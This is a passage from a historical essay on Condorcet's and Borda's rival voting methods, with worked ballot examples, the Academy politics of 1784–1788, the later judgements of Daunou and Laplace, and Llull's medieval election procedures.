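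In the main text, Condorcet instead starts with all the majority propositions. If they form a ranking, the candidate at the top wins. If they form one of the impossible sets, he says to delete "successively" the propositions with the smallest majorities and adopt the opinion that remains. For the 60 voters, this deletes A over B, leaves B over C and C over A, and again elects B.

With three candidates, the two procedures always agree unless majorities tie, because discarding the proposition with the smallest majority leaves the two with the largest. The mathematician Edward Nanson, in *Condorcet's Theoretical Method* (1882), also understood Condorcet to reject the proposition with the smallest majority in this case. Nanson found the rules for four or more candidates "stated so briefly as to be hardly intelligible". Condorcet gave no worked example of them, and Nanson thought it hopeless to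 try to work out what Condorcet had meant.

It is easy to find an election that shows the trouble. Suppose that 15 voters rank four candidates. Eight of them put D first and seven put D last. Leaving D out, 5 voters have the order ABC, 6 have BCA and 4 have CAB. The majorities are then as follows:

| Majority proposition | Votes |
|---|---|
| B is better than C | 11 to 4 |
| C is better than A | 10 to 5 |
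| A is better than B | 9 to 6 |
| D is better than A | 8 to 7 |
| D is better than B | 8 to 7 |
| D is better than C | 8 to 7 |

D beats everyone and has more than half of the first places. But A, B and C beat one another in a cycle, so the six propositions contradict one another, and Condorcet's instruction to delete those with the smallest majorities applies. The smallest majorities are D's three victories. Deleting them doesn't break the cycle, but also deleting A over B does. B is then ranked above C and C above A, while D is left unranked.

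Condorcet can't have wanted this, since it eliminates the candidate his method was supposed to elect. He may have meant to delete only propositions that belong to a cycle, but he doesn't say so. The instruction in the preface is also incomplete. Starting from the top, the electors accept B over C and C over A. If that counts as a result, B wins. If they have to go on until they can place D, they next come to A over B, which contradicts what they have accepted. D wins if they skip that proposition, but Condorcet doesn't tell them to skip it.

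Nanson also quotes a different rule from another of Condorcet's writings. If nobody beats everybody, the electors are to prefer the candidate who beats the most rivals. If several candidates are equal on this count, the electors are to choose the one who wins by a greater majority or loses by a smaller one. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, B does both, with the largest victory, 42 to 18, and the narrowest defeat, 33 to 27. But if B beat C by 35 to 25 and C beat A by 42 to 18, with A still beating B by 33 to 27, C would have the largest victory and B the narrowest defeat. The rule would then fail to choose between them, while both instructions in the Essay would elect B. In the passage Nanson quotes, Condorcet admitted that the general rules were complicated and awkward to apply.

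The rest of the book did little to clarify his meaning. The British mathematician Isaac Todhunter (1820–1884), whose verdict Barnett repeats, wrote that its "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel" in the mathematical works he knew. The complaint is harsh but has some basis. In one passage on three options, Condorcet poses four problems, but the fourth repeats the second in different words and with a different symbol. Barnett agrees with the scholars who find the deletion instruction vague, though she also cites the economist H. P. Young, who in 1988 proposed reading it as a rule for finding the most probable ranking.

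These difficulties affect only elections where the majorities conflict. A reader can reject both instructions, or fail to understand them, and still accept that a candidate who beats every rival should win.

### Setting aside the candidate who loses to both

The first group of 60 voters also provides an argument for C that does not use probabilities. A loses to B by 35 to 25 and to C by 37 to 23, and Condorcet calls A the candidate furthest from the wish of the majority. If A is eliminated for that reason, the electors need only choose between B and C. The majority decides a contest between two candidates, and it prefers C to B by 41 to 19.

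A run-off between the two candidates with the most first places also reduces the field to two, but it would exclude C, who beats both of the others, and then elect B over A by 35 to 25. The argument avoids this by excluding a candidate for pairwise defeats instead of for having too few first places.

Borda would have found it hard to object to either step alone. He had ruled out A in his own example for the same reason, and he accepted ordinary voting for two candidates. Combining the steps also requires assuming that, once A is out, where voters ranked A is irrelevant to the choice between B and C.

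This doesn't affect the result in the 60-voter example, where C wins either way. It does matter in the earlier five-voter example, where three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them BCA, making A the Condorcet winner and B the Borda winner. C loses to both rivals there, so under this argument C is eliminated and A is elected. A supporter of Borda can agree that C shouldn't get the post and still count C's position on the ballots as evidence about A and B. A supporter of Condorcet needs a separate reason to rule that evidence out, because eliminating C only assumes that it is irrelevant.

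The argument also depends on the usual assumptions that voters rank sincerely and would keep the same order in a smaller field. If some of A's 23 supporters ranked C above B only to hurt B, whom they saw as A's more dangerous rival, the 41 votes for C over B overstate C's support.

The elimination method has a different limit when there are more than three candidates, because there may be no candidate who loses every contest and can be excluded. With three candidates and no ties, if one beats both of the others, whoever loses the remaining contest has lost to everybody and can be excluded. But on the four-candidate ballots ADBC, BDCA and CDAB, D is the Condorcet winner, while A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the elimination cannot begin.

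## Condorcet's case against Borda, 1784 to 1788

Condorcet's argument against Borda's points system takes up a few pages near the end of the Essay's preface, and he probably wrote them late. Both men presented their work on voting to the Academy in the same week of July 1784, over three meetings, and the minutes list both as present at all three. Brian, who published the minutes, believes Condorcet already had a manuscript of the book and added the passage on Borda before sending it to the printer.

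### Three meetings in July

On Wednesday 14 July Condorcet told the Academy that he meant to publish a book on majority decisions. He asked for two referees, because the royal press would print it only with the Academy's approval. Bossut and Coulomb, two of his closest colleagues, refereed the book and read out a favourable report that Saturday. On Wednesday 21 July Borda read his memoir.

Condorcet was the Academy's Permanent Secretary and edited its yearly volumes, which ran about three years late. The volume for 1781 was then in press, with a list of contents dated April, but he added Borda's nine-page paper with a summary. Borda's paper therefore came out in 1784, a year before the Essay.

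Brian explains this as academic politics, in which Borda wanted credit for having the idea first and Condorcet gave it to him quickly so that nothing would delay the book. The dates and the late insertion are well documented, but the bargain is Brian's inference. The referees had already reported in the book's favour, and there is no sign that Borda tried to obstruct it. Condorcet, as secretary, might have acted simply because he thought the paper was good.

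In the summary, Condorcet, if he was the author, called Borda's observations on the faults of the ordinary election "very important and absolutely new". He explained the points method accurately but didn't recommend it. He also added a criticism, not found in Borda's memoir, of elections that repeat the ballot until somebody has a majority. He wrote that voters in such elections end up choosing among the candidates they think can win, so the method does more to prevent a bad choice than to find the best one.

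### The claim to 1770

The footnote dating Borda's ideas to 1770 gives 16 June as the day he presented them to the Academy, which would put him fourteen years ahead of Condorcet. But historians have found no paper from that year and no mention of one in the archives, and Borda had an obvious reason to make the claim a week after Condorcet announced his book.

Some evidence supports Borda's claim. The date is precise, and 16 June 1770 was a Saturday, one of the two weekdays on which the Academy met in July 1784. According to Brian, the members were discussing reforms of the Academy at the end of the 1760s, which would have given Borda an occasion to talk about how it voted. The summary also repeats the claim as a fact. Condorcet had belonged to the Academy since 1769 and, as Secretary, was well placed to check it. He gained nothing by conceding that a rival had been first, unless Brian is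 right that he wanted to keep Borda quiet. He conceded it again in the Essay, where he wrote that Borda had noticed the fault in ordinary elections "before us".

Borda's opening remark, that he had never heard anyone object to the ordinary election, may be a further clue. Four days earlier he had attended the meeting where the report on Condorcet's book was presented, and the book contains that objection. He may have drafted the sentence long before, the report may not have covered that part of the book, or he may have chosen to ignore the objection.

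In 1770 Borda probably said something about elections, but it is unclear how much. The word "ideas" in the footnote could mean his complaint about plurality without the points, or the points without the proof that they equal the votes won in pairs. The earliest firm date for the method as we have it is 21 July 1784.

### Two camps and a shared commission

Borda and Condorcet belonged to opposing groups in the Academy. Borda followed the naturalist Buffon, and Condorcet was the protégé of the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert, who fought Buffon over the Academy's affairs for decades. When d'Alembert died in 1783, he left Condorcet his property. They also differed in politics. Borda was a monarchist who supported the minister Jacques Necker, while Condorcet was a close friend of Necker's opponent Jacques Turgot, who ran the king's finances from 1774 to 1776. Both sides wanted to set up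 provincial assemblies to help with taxes and local government, but Turgot's side wanted to give them more power.

The division between the camps wasn't rigid, since Barnett notes that d'Alembert had praised Borda's early mathematics. But in a 1775 letter to Turgot, Condorcet scoffed at Borda for having left geometry for *physicaille*, roughly "petty physics". Brian uses the same word for Condorcet's view of the points method, and contrasts it with the "metaphysics of calculation" that Condorcet thought he was practising. That may well have been Condorcet's view, but he wrote the letter nine years before Borda's paper, so it is evidence of his low opinion of Borda and little evidence of what he thought of the method.

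The economist Duncan Black, by contrast, wrote in 1958 that Borda and Condorcet were close friends all their lives. Barnett has found no other historian who repeats this. Black's evidence was a letter in which Borda answered Condorcet's criticisms of his work on fluids. Borda joked that "we will not both go to Paradise, except to argue about fluids", and ended by embracing Condorcet with all his heart. The ending may be only a polite formula, but the joke is good-humoured, and the letter shows that the two could disagree about science directly and civilly.

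They also worked together later, on the metric system. In 1790 the National Assembly asked the Academy to replace France's many local weights and measures. Borda chaired the commission for this work, and Condorcet was a member and helped persuade the Assembly to pay for it. Both were then among the four men who supervised the measurements. This is hard to reconcile with a lasting feud. They were probably colleagues who disagreed on most questions but could cooperate when the Academy needed them to.

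### Eighty-one voters

In the Essay, Condorcet refers to Borda only as "a celebrated Geometer", though Academy members would have known whom he meant. He grants that the method is very simple and that a good choice of values for the places would avoid many of the cases in which the ordinary election goes against the majority, but adds that the method "is not strictly protected from that drawback". To prove this, he gives the following ballots.

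| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 69 to 12. Borda's method adds up the votes each candidate wins in these pairs, which gives A 41 + 60 = 101, B 40 + 69 = 109 and C 21 + 12 = 33. B wins on points, although a majority prefers A to B.

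A much smaller electorate can produce the same conflict, as with the three ABC and two BCA voters discussed earlier. But a supporter of points can resolve that case by making a second place worth less than a third of a first place, so that A wins. Condorcet's description of the method allows this change. He says only that a second place is worth less than a first and a third place less than a second, and omits the equal steps that Borda had argued for. He therefore needed ballots on which the conflict would remain whatever values were chosen.

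These ballots meet that requirement because of how the places fall:

| | First places | Second places | Last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 39 | 11 |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 |

A and B have the same number of last places, and their first and second places are the same two numbers the other way round. Let a first place be worth 1, a second place s and a last place 0. A then scores 31 + 39s and B scores 39 + 31s, so B leads A by

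(39 + 31s) − (31 + 39s) = 8 − 8s = 8(1 − s).

This is positive whenever s is less than 1, that is, whenever a first place is worth more than a second. If s equals 1, the two tie at 70. Giving last place a value other than 0 adds the same amount to both totals, so no scoring rule that values a first place above a second can elect A.

The ordinary election would also choose B here, with 39 first places to A's 31. Borda had offered his method as a way to avoid results that go against the majority, but on these ballots it gives the same winner as the method it was supposed to replace. The fault is still far milder than the one Borda had found, where the winner loses to both rivals, because B loses to A by a single vote and beats C overwhelmingly.

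A few pages before this, Condorcet gives two examples without vote totals. Barnett includes both in a classroom project on the two texts. In one, A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. In the other, with five candidates, A beats everybody, B beats everybody except A, and the other three form a cycle. Barnett takes the examples as a sign that contradictory majorities need not make it difficult to choose a winner. Read literally, the deletion rule in the main text of the Essay can discard a candidate who beats every rival. The examples make it harder to believe that Condorcet meant the rule to have that effect, though they don't explain how it works.

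All of these examples are in the 1785 preface. The two groups of 60 voters appear around page 60, and the discussion of Borda begins on page 177. This gap is consistent with Brian's view that Condorcet added the discussion of Borda late. The best-known explanation of the problem with points dates from three years after the Essay.

### The appendix of 1788

In 1788 Condorcet published a book on the provincial assemblies that Turgot's followers had long wanted. He was in opposition again, Necker had returned to office, and the government was preparing to summon the Estates General, the old national assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners. Brian thinks the book came too late to affect events. Its first appendix covers how to discover the will of the plurality in an election, and fills nine pages of the English edition, *On the Constitution and the Functions of Provincial Assemblies* (1994).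 Condorcet was writing for citizens who might have to vote in the new assemblies, so he used simple arithmetic instead of probability.

Condorcet calls the candidates Peter, Paul and Jack, and objects that the points method judges between Peter and Paul using votes that compare one of them with Jack. He argues that a method that relies on irrelevant information is bound to make mistakes, however many points it gives each place. He thinks the ordinary election has the opposite defect, since it ignores comparisons that ought to count.

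The 81 ballots show what he means. A gets one more vote than B when the two are compared directly, but B gets nine more votes against C than A does, 69 to 60. The difference is B's 8-point lead, which therefore comes entirely from comparisons with C, who has no chance of winning. As with the five voters discussed earlier, moving C can change the result. If nine of the ten BCA voters vote BAC instead, A wins by 110 points to 109, although the vote between A and B is still 41 to 40.

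If C withdrew, A would beat B by 41 to 40, and Borda would have had to accept the result because he trusted the ordinary count between two candidates. By his reasoning, the electors as a whole prefer A when C is absent and B when C is present, even though no elector has changed their mind about A or B. This is the most awkward consequence of the example for him. The economist Kenneth Arrow later turned a similar idea into a general condition on voting methods.

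Condorcet's own method doesn't entirely escape the charge. In his 60-voter cycle, both of his instructions elect B, even though more voters prefer A to B. If six of the 17 BCA voters change to BAC, the A–B and B–C contests stay the same, but A now beats C by 31 to 29 instead of losing by 35 to 25. A becomes the Condorcet winner and is elected instead of B because six voters moved C below A.

Condorcet could reply that he considers the third candidate only when the majorities contradict one another and somebody has to win, whereas Borda's point totals depend on the third candidate in every election with three or more candidates. This difference matters because a candidate who beats all the others will still win after the ballots change, so long as that candidate still beats them all. But the principle is narrower than the one Condorcet states in the appendix, where comparisons with Jack are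 irrelevant to the choice between Peter and Paul.

### What Borda could have answered

Historians know of no reply by Borda to either text, but his memoir contains the premises for one. He held that a candidate's claim depends on all the places the electors give him, and that the value of his support is the sum of the votes he wins in every pair. A vote for B over C therefore counts as much as a vote for A over B. A's majority over B is the smallest possible with 81 voters, and there seems little reason to let it outweigh B's much stronger showing against C.

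The ballots lend this some support. Only one of the 41 voters who prefer A to B puts C between them, compared with ten of the 40 who prefer B to A. If we count the places separating A and B on each ballot, as Borda's equal steps require, A's supporters put A ahead by a total of 40 + 2 = 42 places, and B's supporters put B ahead by 30 + 20 = 50. The two groups are almost the same size, and on this measure B's supporters have the stronger preference. But De Grazia, in questioning the equal steps, doubted that places measure strength of preference at all, and anyone who shares that doubt will not be persuaded by these totals.

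Condorcet's theory of probability gives Borda another possible objection. If each voter has a 0.6 chance of judging a pair correctly, a majority of one makes the odds only 3 to 2 that A is better than B. Condorcet had wanted people to be able to trust a decision carried by the narrowest margin, but his own formula gives them very little reason to trust this one. The odds still favour A, however. To use the votes about C against A, Borda would have needed to show from probability that they are evidence about A and B, and his memoir doesn't attempt this.

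The reply about the narrow margin also depends on the ballots Condorcet chose. He could have given A a much larger majority over B. For example, 37 of 100 voters could vote ABC, 14 BAC, 25 BCA and 24 CAB. A then beats B by 61 to 39 and C by 51 to 49. If a first place is worth 1 point and a second place s points, with s at most 1, A scores 37 + 38s and B scores 39 + 37s. B leads by 2 − s, so again no scoring rule elects A. Borda could no longer dismiss A's majority over B as a single vote. He could point out that A barely beats C, while B beats C by 76 to 24. His own method would give B 115 points and A 112. To defend that result, he would have to say that a candidate can lose a direct contest by 22 votes in a hundred and still be the one the electors want.

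The narrow margin makes the 81-voter example too easy to dismiss, because the disagreement between Condorcet and Borda doesn't depend on that margin. A close result helps Borda's supporters, and Donald Saari has since reanalysed the same ballots in Borda's favour. Condorcet held that a majority for A over B settles which of them is better, and that votes about C are irrelevant. Borda treats that majority as one set of votes among several.

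### Whether there was a debate

Brian concludes that the documents don't support the idea of a dialogue between the two men, and rule out an explicit controversy. He attributes the publication of their works at nearly the same time to tensions within the Academy and the way it worked. He is surely right that nobody should imagine an exchange of arguments in the summer of 1784. Borda's memoir doesn't mention Condorcet or answer anything in the Essay, and the minutes of 21 July record that Borda read it but don't mention a discussion.

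Brian goes a little too far in playing down the controversy between Borda and Condorcet. In 1785 Condorcet described Borda's method in print and rejected it because of a counterexample that no choice of points could fix. In 1788 he gave a general reason for the failure. Brian emphasises that the two men had different mathematical ambitions, which is true of the Essay as a whole, with its hundreds of pages on probability. But he also observes that the passage on Borda is purely numerical, like Borda's own paper. Condorcet argued there with ranked ballots and addition, as Borda had, and Borda could have answered him in the same way.

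We can only guess why Borda didn't reply to Condorcet in print. Barnett wonders whether he knew of the remarks in the Essay, since they were deep inside a very long book. He may have known and not cared, as elections were a small part of his work, or he may have replied in a letter that is now lost. His letter about fluids shows that he was willing to answer Condorcet when he thought the subject worth it. After 1789 the Revolution and then the metric system took up his time. He outlived Condorcet by nearly five years, but no one has found anything more that he published about voting.

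## How French critics and the Academy judged the two methods, 1789 to 1812

The Revolution gave the French many more elections, but no popular election used Borda's point system or Condorcet's pairwise comparisons. According to Barnett, when local assemblies chose deputies for the National Convention in 1792, some held a run-off between the two leading candidates if nobody had a majority, and others voted aloud to avoid counting ballots. Ranked ballots came into regular use only at the National Institute, the learned society that replaced the royal academies in 1795. Condorcet had the best chance of anyone to write pairwise voting into law, but he chose not to.

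### Condorcet's scheme of 1793

In February 1793 Condorcet presented the Convention with a draft constitution that left out the method he had recommended in the Essay. To elect deputies, citizens would vote twice in their local assemblies. First they would nominate people, and officials would make a short list of those with the most nominations. Then each citizen would fill in a ballot with two columns, a first and a supplementary one, each with room for as many names as there were places. Anyone named in the first column by more than half the voters would win a place. If places remained, officials would add the votes from both columns and give the remaining places to the people with the highest totals.

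Condorcet was now looking for people whom most voters thought fit for office, which is easier than finding who would beat each of the others. The size of the electorate probably explains the change. The historian Gueniffey notes that voters in the Revolution judged people rather than policies and were supposed to compare everyone eligible. About 60 per cent of voting citizens could be chosen as electors in 1790–1792, so a voter in a canton of 600 needed an informed opinion of some 350 people, who make 61,075 pairs. Even with a short list, officials across France would have had to count every pair by hand, while a two-column ballot needs only two tallies for each name.

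The scheme's simplicity has a drawback when there is a single place to fill and each column holds one name. Suppose eleven voters have these rankings: one ABC, four BAC, four CAB, one BCA and one CBA. B and C have five first places each, one short of a majority, so the second column is added. This gives A 9 mentions, B 7 and C 6. A wins, although A loses to both B and C by 6 to 5. Borda had begun his memoir by describing this fault, the election of a Condorcet loser.

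The scheme does little better on the 81 ballots that Condorcet had used against Borda. No candidate has the 41 first places needed for a majority, and adding the first and second columns gives A and B 70 mentions each, so they tie even though a majority prefers A to B. If one of the 30 ABC voters writes C in the second column instead of B, A wins by 70 to 69. Voters therefore have good reason to fill the second column with a candidate who has little chance of winning.

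The republic of Geneva tried the scheme, and the Genevan mathematician Simon Lhuilier published a critique of it in 1794. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, reports Lhuilier's finding that the scheme could fail to elect a Condorcet winner. McLean also describes the scheme as designed to elect such candidates. That description seems generous, because no step in the scheme compares two candidates with each other.

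The Convention never adopted the draft. When the Committee of Public Safety replaced it with another, Condorcet published a protest, and an order for his arrest followed on 8 July 1793. The biographical entry *Condorcet, Marie-Jean-Antoine-Nicolas Caritat, Marquis De* records that he hid in Paris until 25 March 1794. He died in custody a few days later, so he took no part in the arguments at the Institute.

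### When the Institute used Borda's points

Historians agree that the Institute used Borda's points method to elect members, but they disagree about when it started and stopped. The web page *Jean-Charles de Borda* summarises one version, from Jean Mascart's 1919 biography of Borda.

| Account | Adopted | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | 1795 | Kept for some elections after the review of 1801 |
| McLean | 1796 | 1800 |
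| Stefansson | 1796 | 1803 |
| Mascart's biography | About year VI (1797–98) | By year VIII (1799–1800) |

The first two starting dates may refer to the same measure, since the law founding the Institute dates from October 1795 and its detailed rules from April 1796. Year VI is too late, judging by a defence of the method that the Spanish mathematician José Isidoro Morales wrote after reading in a newspaper that the Institute had adopted it. He had the work sent to Paris, and De Grazia dates its dispatch to the first month of year VI, so the Institute must have adopted the method before that year began or very soon after.

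De Grazia also says that the old royal Academy elected its officers by Borda's method soon after Borda read his memoir. This is probably a mistake, because De Grazia relied on Mascart, who dates the practice to about year VI, after the royal Academy had closed. Barnett and McLean both place the first use at the Institute.

The end of the points method is harder to date. Napoleon Bonaparte, whom the Institute had elected by points in 1797, served briefly as its president, and in March 1800 he asked for a review of the balloting system. Barnett calls this his only intervention in the running of the Institute. According to McLean, the Institute replaced the points in 1800 with a system devised by a commission that included Laplace. Stefansson writes that Napoleon got the method abolished in 1803. The Institute printed the resulting report that year, and the government reorganised the Institute,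 so either event could explain the date. According to Barnett, the Institute kept the points for some kinds of election and used other methods for the rest.

Most likely, Napoleon's request for a review in 1800 ended the general use of Borda's points, and they survived for a while in particular elections. Barnett and McLean can't both be right if McLean means that the Institute gave up the points entirely. There is firmer evidence that Napoleon asked for a review and that the method declined afterwards, but none of these accounts gives his reason.

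Morales's defence had no effect on these judgements. According to the modern edition of his work by Morales and de Lara Ródenas, he was a liberal from Huelva who wrote on education as well as mathematics and later went into exile. He published *Memoria matemática sobre el cálculo de la opinión en las elecciones* in 1797 and an appendix in 1805. McLean credits him with working out a justification for Borda's points from scratch. Morales thought the points suitable for choosing among people but not among propositions, whereas Borda had extended his rules to both at the end of his memoir. The Institute put the book in its library and asked Borda to speak about it. He apparently never did, and McLean believes the book lay unread there for almost two centuries.

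### Ranking a rival last

The members of the Institute soon learned how to take advantage of the points. Suppose three voters have the ranking ABC and two have BAC. If everyone is sincere, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. But B's two supporters can do better by pretending to like C:

| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ABC, 2 BAC (sincere) | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 ABC, 2 BCA (B's supporters lie) | 6 | 7 | 2 |

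The two voters who rank B first move A from second place to last, which takes a point from A on each of their ballots. C gains those points but is still too far behind to win. B wins, although three of the five voters put A first.

A's supporters can respond with the same tactic. If they vote ACB, A wins after all, with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4. C finishes one point behind A, although every voter sincerely ranks C last.

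The same lie would fail under pairwise voting here, because A still beats both B and C by 3 to 2. Pairwise voting can be manipulated in other cases, though. Voters who prefer B to A can't change the result between those two by ranking A last, since they have already voted for B in that pair. But they can make A lose to C, and if B beats C, the result is a cycle. Whether B then wins depends on the rule for resolving cycles.

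Borda reportedly answered the complaint about false rankings by saying, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." Barnett takes the remark from Mascart's biography, which appeared 120 years after Borda's death in 1799. McLean says that Pierre Daunou, a historian and politician at the Institute, confirms it in a report printed in 1803. In a passage quoted in the University of Fribourg lecture slides *La pensée politique francophone*, Daunou writes that electors at the Institute had been seen helping their favourite by deliberately ranking the strongest competitors last. This is good evidence that false ranking was a real problem, but weaker evidence for Borda's exact words.

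If Borda did say it, he was making a large concession, because his memoir had taken sincere rankings for granted. That assumption is unreliable in an academy whose members care who joins them and know which candidates are strong.

### Daunou's report

Daunou (1761–1840) had known Condorcet before the Terror, but in 1795 he recommended Borda's method to the Institute. He also carried out the review that Napoleon requested. He had changed his mind about the method by July 1801, when he presented his report on elections by ballot.

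He held that any system of election should produce good choices and establish accurately what the electors want. He noted that when electors are not unanimous, people usually take the will of the greatest number for the general will. His definition of the greatest number was close to Condorcet's, and so was much of his case against Borda's points.

One of Daunou's objections was that an elector who may write only 3, 2 and 1 beside the names of A, B and C shows the order in which he ranks them, but not how much he prefers one to another. If another candidate enters, their places may change even though the elector's esteem for A compared with B does not. Daunou was astonished that anyone could confuse rank with esteem. He also warned that calculations built on false premises produce only a well-connected series of errors, and that the mathematics then leads people to respect illusions.

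His more damaging objection extends Condorcet's complaint of 1788 about irrelevant comparisons. The point gap between two candidates depends on how many others stand and where voters rank them, whereas a preference between two candidates is "a simple, constant, determined comparison, independent of all other relations". *La pensée politique francophone* illustrates this with 21 voters, using Borda's scale on which last place earns 1 point. If only A and B stand, and 13 voters prefer A, then A wins by 34 points to 29. If C also stands, and the 13 rank C last while the other eight rank C between B and A, then B wins by 50 points to 47.

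| Candidates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 34 | 29 | – |
| A, B and C | 47 | 50 | 29 |

Adding C makes B the winner, although voters still prefer A to B by 13 to 8. B's supporters could therefore benefit from nominating C, even if C had no hope of winning.

An observer who sees only eight BCA ballots can't tell whether the voters honestly ranked A last or all preferred A to C and lied about it. This weakens the argument that the distance between two names shows how strongly a voter prefers one of them, because a voter who knows that distance counts has a reason to exaggerate it.

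Daunou was less reliable on what Borda had written. He claimed that any attentive reader of the memoir would see that its method rested on inaccurate and incomplete observations, but Barnett finds that Daunou himself had misunderstood the part on pairwise votes. Daunou's contrast between variable points and constant comparisons is therefore too sharp, because Borda's points are sums of those comparisons. With C in the race, A wins 13 votes against B and 13 against C, while B wins 8 against A and 21 against C. C's presence adds a term to each sum but doesn't change the votes between A and B. Daunou needed to explain why the extra terms shouldn't count. Condorcet had argued that a comparison with C gives no information about whether A is better than B, and Daunou's objection works if we accept that.

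Daunou also proposed a rule of his own. Barberà, Bossert and Suzumura (2021), in *Daunou’s Voting Rule and the Lexicographic Assignment of Priorities*, describe it in three steps:

1. If a candidate beats every other, elect that candidate.
2. If there is none, strike out any candidate who loses to every other.
3. Elect whoever has the most first places among those who remain.

The order of the steps determines which demand takes priority when they conflict. Barberà and colleagues call this a lexicographic rule, after the way dictionaries sort words by their second letter only when the first letters are the same.

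The second step can matter when there are four candidates. Suppose 15 voters rank A, B and C so that five have the order ABC, six BCA and four CAB, which makes a cycle. Seven of them (two from the first group, three from the second and two from the third) put a fourth candidate, D, first, and the other eight put D last. D has by far the most first places but loses to each of the others by 8 to 7. Daunou's rule eliminates D, and B then wins with six first places against A's five and C's four.

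With three candidates and no ties, the second step of Daunou's rule never applies. If no candidate beats both rivals, the three form a cycle, so none loses to both, and the rule elects the candidate with the most first places. In Condorcet's 60-voter example of a cycle, that is A, with 23 first places, even though 35 voters prefer C to A. Both of Condorcet's instructions elect B. Daunou's rule is much clearer than those instructions and can't discard a candidate who beats everyone, but in a cycle it uses only first choices, which both Borda and Condorcet had thought too little information.

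Barnett doesn't suggest that the Institute adopted this rule, but its members did follow another of Daunou's recommendations, to use different methods for different kinds of election.

### Laplace's argument for the points

Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827) justified Borda's points better than Borda had, but advised against using them. He published the supporting calculation in his 1812 treatise on probability and explained it in words in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), which grew out of his 1795 lecture.

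Laplace imagines that each voter has an urn with an endless supply of balls and gives each candidate a number proportional to that candidate's merit. If the ballots showed these numbers, he says, we would add them up and elect the candidate with the highest total, but they show only the order. He therefore considers every set of numbers that fits a ballot's order, treats all the sets as equally admissible, and gives each candidate the average of their numbers across those sets.

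For example, suppose a voter gives six balls to the first of three candidates and different numbers from 1 to 5 to the other two, with the larger going to the second candidate. There are ten such pairs, from 2 and 1 up to 5 and 4. Across all ten, the second candidate averages 4 balls and the third averages 2. The averages of 6, 4 and 2 are in the ratio 3:2:1. Starting from another number of balls gives the same ratio.

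The modern version drops the balls. If the merits of m candidates fall independently and evenly over a range from 0 to 1, they cut the range into m + 1 gaps, and no gap is longer on average than any other. The expected merit of the candidate in kth place from the bottom is therefore

k/(m + 1),

or ¼, ½ and ¾ for three candidates. Borda had said only that we have no reason to place the middle candidate nearer to one neighbour than to the other. Laplace turns this into a statement about averages, which allows for large errors on any single ballot and so partly answers Daunou's point that a rank is not a measure of esteem.

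The result depends on the assumption that merits are spread evenly, and Laplace's treatment of propositions shows how much. One candidate's merit doesn't exclude another's, he says, but if propositions contradict one another, only one can be true. A voter choosing among them has a fixed supply of balls, representing certainty, to divide among them all. The average shares for n propositions, starting from the last, are then proportional to

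1/n, 1/n + 1/(n − 1), 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + 1/(n − 2),

and so on. For three propositions this gives points of 2, 5 and 11, so the step from second place to first is twice the step from third to second. The difference can affect the outcome. On three ABC ballots and two BCA ballots, Borda's points elect B, but these points give A and B 37 each. Like Morales, Laplace thus confined the argument for Borda's points to elections among people.

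He also took it as obvious that an assembly prefers the candidate with the largest sum of merits. A supporter of Condorcet would dispute this. If three voters think A slightly better than B and two think B far better than A, B can have the larger sum even though a majority prefers A. The calculation shows how to estimate the sum from rankings, but gives no reason to prefer the sum to a majority.

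Laplace himself rejected the points for a practical reason. He wrote that self-interest would lead voters to put their favourite's most formidable rival last, which gives "too great an advantage to the candidates of mediocre merit". For example, suppose three of seven voters rank the candidates ABC, three rank them BAC and one ranks them CAB. On sincere ballots, A has 10 points, B has 9 and C has 2. If A's three supporters put B last and B's three put A last, C wins with 8 points against 7 for A and 6 for B, although six of the seven voters think C the worst. Laplace added that societies that had tried the method had given it up.

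He preferred to repeat the ballot until a candidate had more than half the votes. He argued that this method can't elect a candidate whom the majority rejects, and that although such elections might in theory never end, in practice voters want to finish and soon form a majority. The summary of Borda's memoir in the Academy's volume had treated the same behaviour as a fault. A majority formed this way may include many voters who have only given up on someone they liked better.

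Laplace also observed that ranked ballots already allow a comparison between every pair of candidates, so further elections could reveal nothing new. In that chapter he never considered using these comparisons, as Condorcet had, to look for a candidate who beats each of the others.

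## How the two methods were forgotten and recovered

After Daunou and Laplace, almost nobody took the argument further. McLean and London judge in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting* (1992) that Condorcet's work on voting had been forgotten by about 1820. Iain McLean, a political scientist, had written in 1990 that people had discovered the theory of voting four times and lost it three times. He credited the discoveries to Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa in the Middle Ages, Borda and Condorcet in the 1780s, Charles Dodgson in the 1870s, and the economists Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow around 1950.

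The French texts stayed in libraries, and Edward Nanson had read them when he improved on both methods in Melbourne in 1882, so the work was not entirely lost. But for long periods nobody built on what earlier writers had found. McLean thinks this was because the subject needed people who knew some algebra and also cared how institutions work, and such people were rare.

### Llull's contests

Llull (c. 1232–1316), a Majorcan philosopher and missionary, described three ways for a religious community to choose its head. The first is in a Latin tract from before 1283, the second in his novel *Blanquerna* of about 1283, and the third in a short paper that he dated Paris, 1 July 1299. *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001) published the tract for the first time, from a manuscript in the Vatican Library.

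In the tract, sixteen members of a chapter are both the voters and the candidates, which makes 120 pairs. The two members of each pair leave the hall, and the other fourteen say on oath which of the two is worthier. The winner gets one dot on the record, however large the majority, and both get one if the vote is tied. The person with the most dots takes the office. Theorists now call this Copeland's rule, after A. H. Copeland, who proposed it in 1951. If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule always elects that person, because they win every contest and each rival loses at least one. Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that Llull's version would have taken 10 to 20 hours.

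In the novel, a nun called Natana explains a shorter procedure. Twenty nuns choose seven electors. The electors and two outsiders they add are the candidates, which makes nine candidates and 36 pairs. The winner is whoever has "the most votes in the most cells", where a cell is the space on the record for one pair. McLean and London took this to mean adding up each candidate's votes over all the pairs, as Borda later did. They also considered counting the contests each candidate won, but thought this reading strained the text.

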